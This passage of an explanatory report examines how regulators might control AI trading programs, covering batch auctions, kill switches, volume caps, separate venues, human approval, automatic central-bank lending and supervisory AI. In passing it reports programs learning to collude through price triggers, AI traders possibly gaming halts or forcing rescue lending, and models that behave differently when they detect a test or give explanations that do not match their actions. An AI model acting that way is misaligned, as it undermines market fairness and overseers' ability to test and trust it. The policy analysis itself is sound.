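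A batch auction by itself would leave the price visible, so programs could still learn to punish a low price in the next auction. Publishing less detailed data would better hide cheating on a cartel, but it would also hide information from honest traders and might not end the collusion. Dou and colleagues' programs used price triggers when there was little random trading and became too cautious when there was a lot, and both behaviors reduced competition. If hiding data affected learning as random trading did, hiding a little could break up a cartel, but hiding too much could recreate its effects. Brunnermeier cites no test of these auctions with learning programs, although researchers could run one cheaply in simulated markets like Dou and colleagues'.

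### Switching off AI traders

EU rules already require a firm to be able to cancel all its own orders at once. Breeden has asked whether the whole market needs a similar kill switch or circuit breaker to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. To stop only AI traders, exchanges would have to know which orders came from them, but current records do not show this.

Brunnermeier warns that such a switch could make a crash worse. Algorithmic market makers supply most of the market's liquidity, so turning them off would remove many buyers when prices are falling. It would also interrupt hedges, trades that protect a firm against losses on other trades. Suppose a firm's program has bought $100 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value, so that a fall in the market would cost the firm almost nothing. If the switch stops the program between the two trades,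 a 5% fall costs the firm $5 million, and its lenders may demand cash.

Brunnermeier argues that the kill switch would be an illusion if markets came to depend on AI, because people could not replace the liquidity lost when the AI was shut off. Regulators would then hesitate to use the switch, and traders would know that they were reluctant.

Trading halts that apply to everyone don't require identifying AI orders, but they can be gamed in the way Brunnermeier warns about. If the market had fallen by 6.9%, a program that had already sold its shares could trigger the halt at 7% by short-selling a few more.

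A cap on trading is less drastic than a shut-off. Kohli's version lets the agents keep trading but limits their daily volume once their combined net trades in a share pass a threshold. This cap reduced the worst falls by 35%. A tighter version reduced them by 59% but was active on more than half of all days. When Kohli combined the original cap with slower trading and varied risk rules, the cap was active on only 0.7% of days. But Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, so they could not learn to sell before the cap took effect.

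### Separate venues and human approval

Brunnermeier thinks a kill switch would be more credible if regulators divided the market in advance into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading by AI. If the AI venue failed, regulators could close it and let essential trades move to the slow one. People who traded on the slow venue would also keep skills that they might lose if programs made every decision.

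But this protection reduces liquidity on ordinary days. In the earlier example, selling a million shares lowered the price by 1 dollar. If only a tenth of the buyers used the human venue, the same sale there might lower the price by 10 dollars. The human venue would be least able to absorb sales when investors rushed into it.

Separate venues may also fail to contain a crash. In 1987, falling futures prices encouraged selling in the stock market, and in 2010 some shares kept falling after the pause in futures trading. Anyone who trades in both venues will carry price movements from one to the other. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be part human and part machine, and a venue that bans programs could not easily exclude a person who does whatever a chatbot recommends.

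Brunnermeier also discusses requiring a person to approve AI trades above a certain size, so that someone is responsible for them. The threshold is hard to set. Suppose a program makes 10,000 trades a day and one employee reviews the largest 1%. In an eight-hour day, the employee has almost five minutes for each trade. If the rule covers the largest 10%, the employee has less than 30 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. Citigroup's error in 2022 happened despite warnings, which were easy to dismiss.

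Even a careful reviewer may not understand why the program wants to make the trade. Brunnermeier notes that approval would then assign blame without restoring human control. Requiring approval would also do little about correlated trading, because a trade that looks sensible to one firm's reviewer may be dangerous if a hundred other firms are making it.

### Faster official responses

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could compress a crisis into minutes, so they want authorities to set up lending facilities that open automatically. A central bank would set the triggers and terms for lending in advance, instead of calling a meeting during the crisis.

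The promise of such lending could prevent a run from starting. In the earlier example, an institution that stayed in the market lost $10 million if the others ran, so it ran whenever it put the chance of that above 42%. If the facility reduced the loss to $4 million, the institution would run only if it put the chance above 83%.

The main objection is that traders who expect a rescue take more risk. Brunnermeier adds that AI traders may learn to create the conditions that force a central bank to lend, even to firms that are insolvent rather than short of cash. Brunnermeier prefers simple, strict rules because detailed ones give traders more to exploit. But a simple trigger for lending is easy to predict. A secret or random trigger would be harder to exploit, though it would do less to reassure an institution deciding whether to run.

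Danielsson and Uthemann also want supervisors to have their own AI systems, linked directly to firms' systems. A supervisor could then query every firm's program about how it would respond to a sudden fall in bond prices, and learn in advance whether most of them would sell.

If supervisors ask a trading program what it would do, its answer may not match what it later does. Brunnermeier notes that an AI system's explanation of its behaviour comes from the same opaque process as the behaviour. Supervisors could instead feed the program simulated prices and watch how it trades, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. Brunnermeier would like supervisors to have a more capable model than any that companies release. That would require control over AI companies' releases, which financial regulators do not have.

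### Official action by December 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has gone furthest towards an international standard. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices", which Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) describes as guidance for senior managers. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the FSB called on institutions to set up safeguards against AI risks.

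*FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB published the final version in mid-October, still with 12 practices. *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) describes them as recommendations that institutions "should consider". Guidance for individual institutions can improve how each one manages its AI, but it leaves the authorities to deal with joint fragility.

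Bruce reports that Breeden's April letter to the British parliament's Treasury Committee described scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding, and work with other countries on AI agents in trading. Project Logos is part of that work. The Bank and the FCA are also discussing governance and accountability for AI agents with industry experts and academics. These steps answer the committee's charge of inaction, but they are limited to research and discussion and place no new limits on AI traders.

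In June, G7 leaders, including those of the United States and the EU's largest economies, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further, including those to finance. In both the United States and the EU, the general rules for automated trading still apply to AI traders. Aldridge argues that American regulators could, without access to any firm's program, add a joint audit to the reports that firms already prepare under official guidance on model risk.
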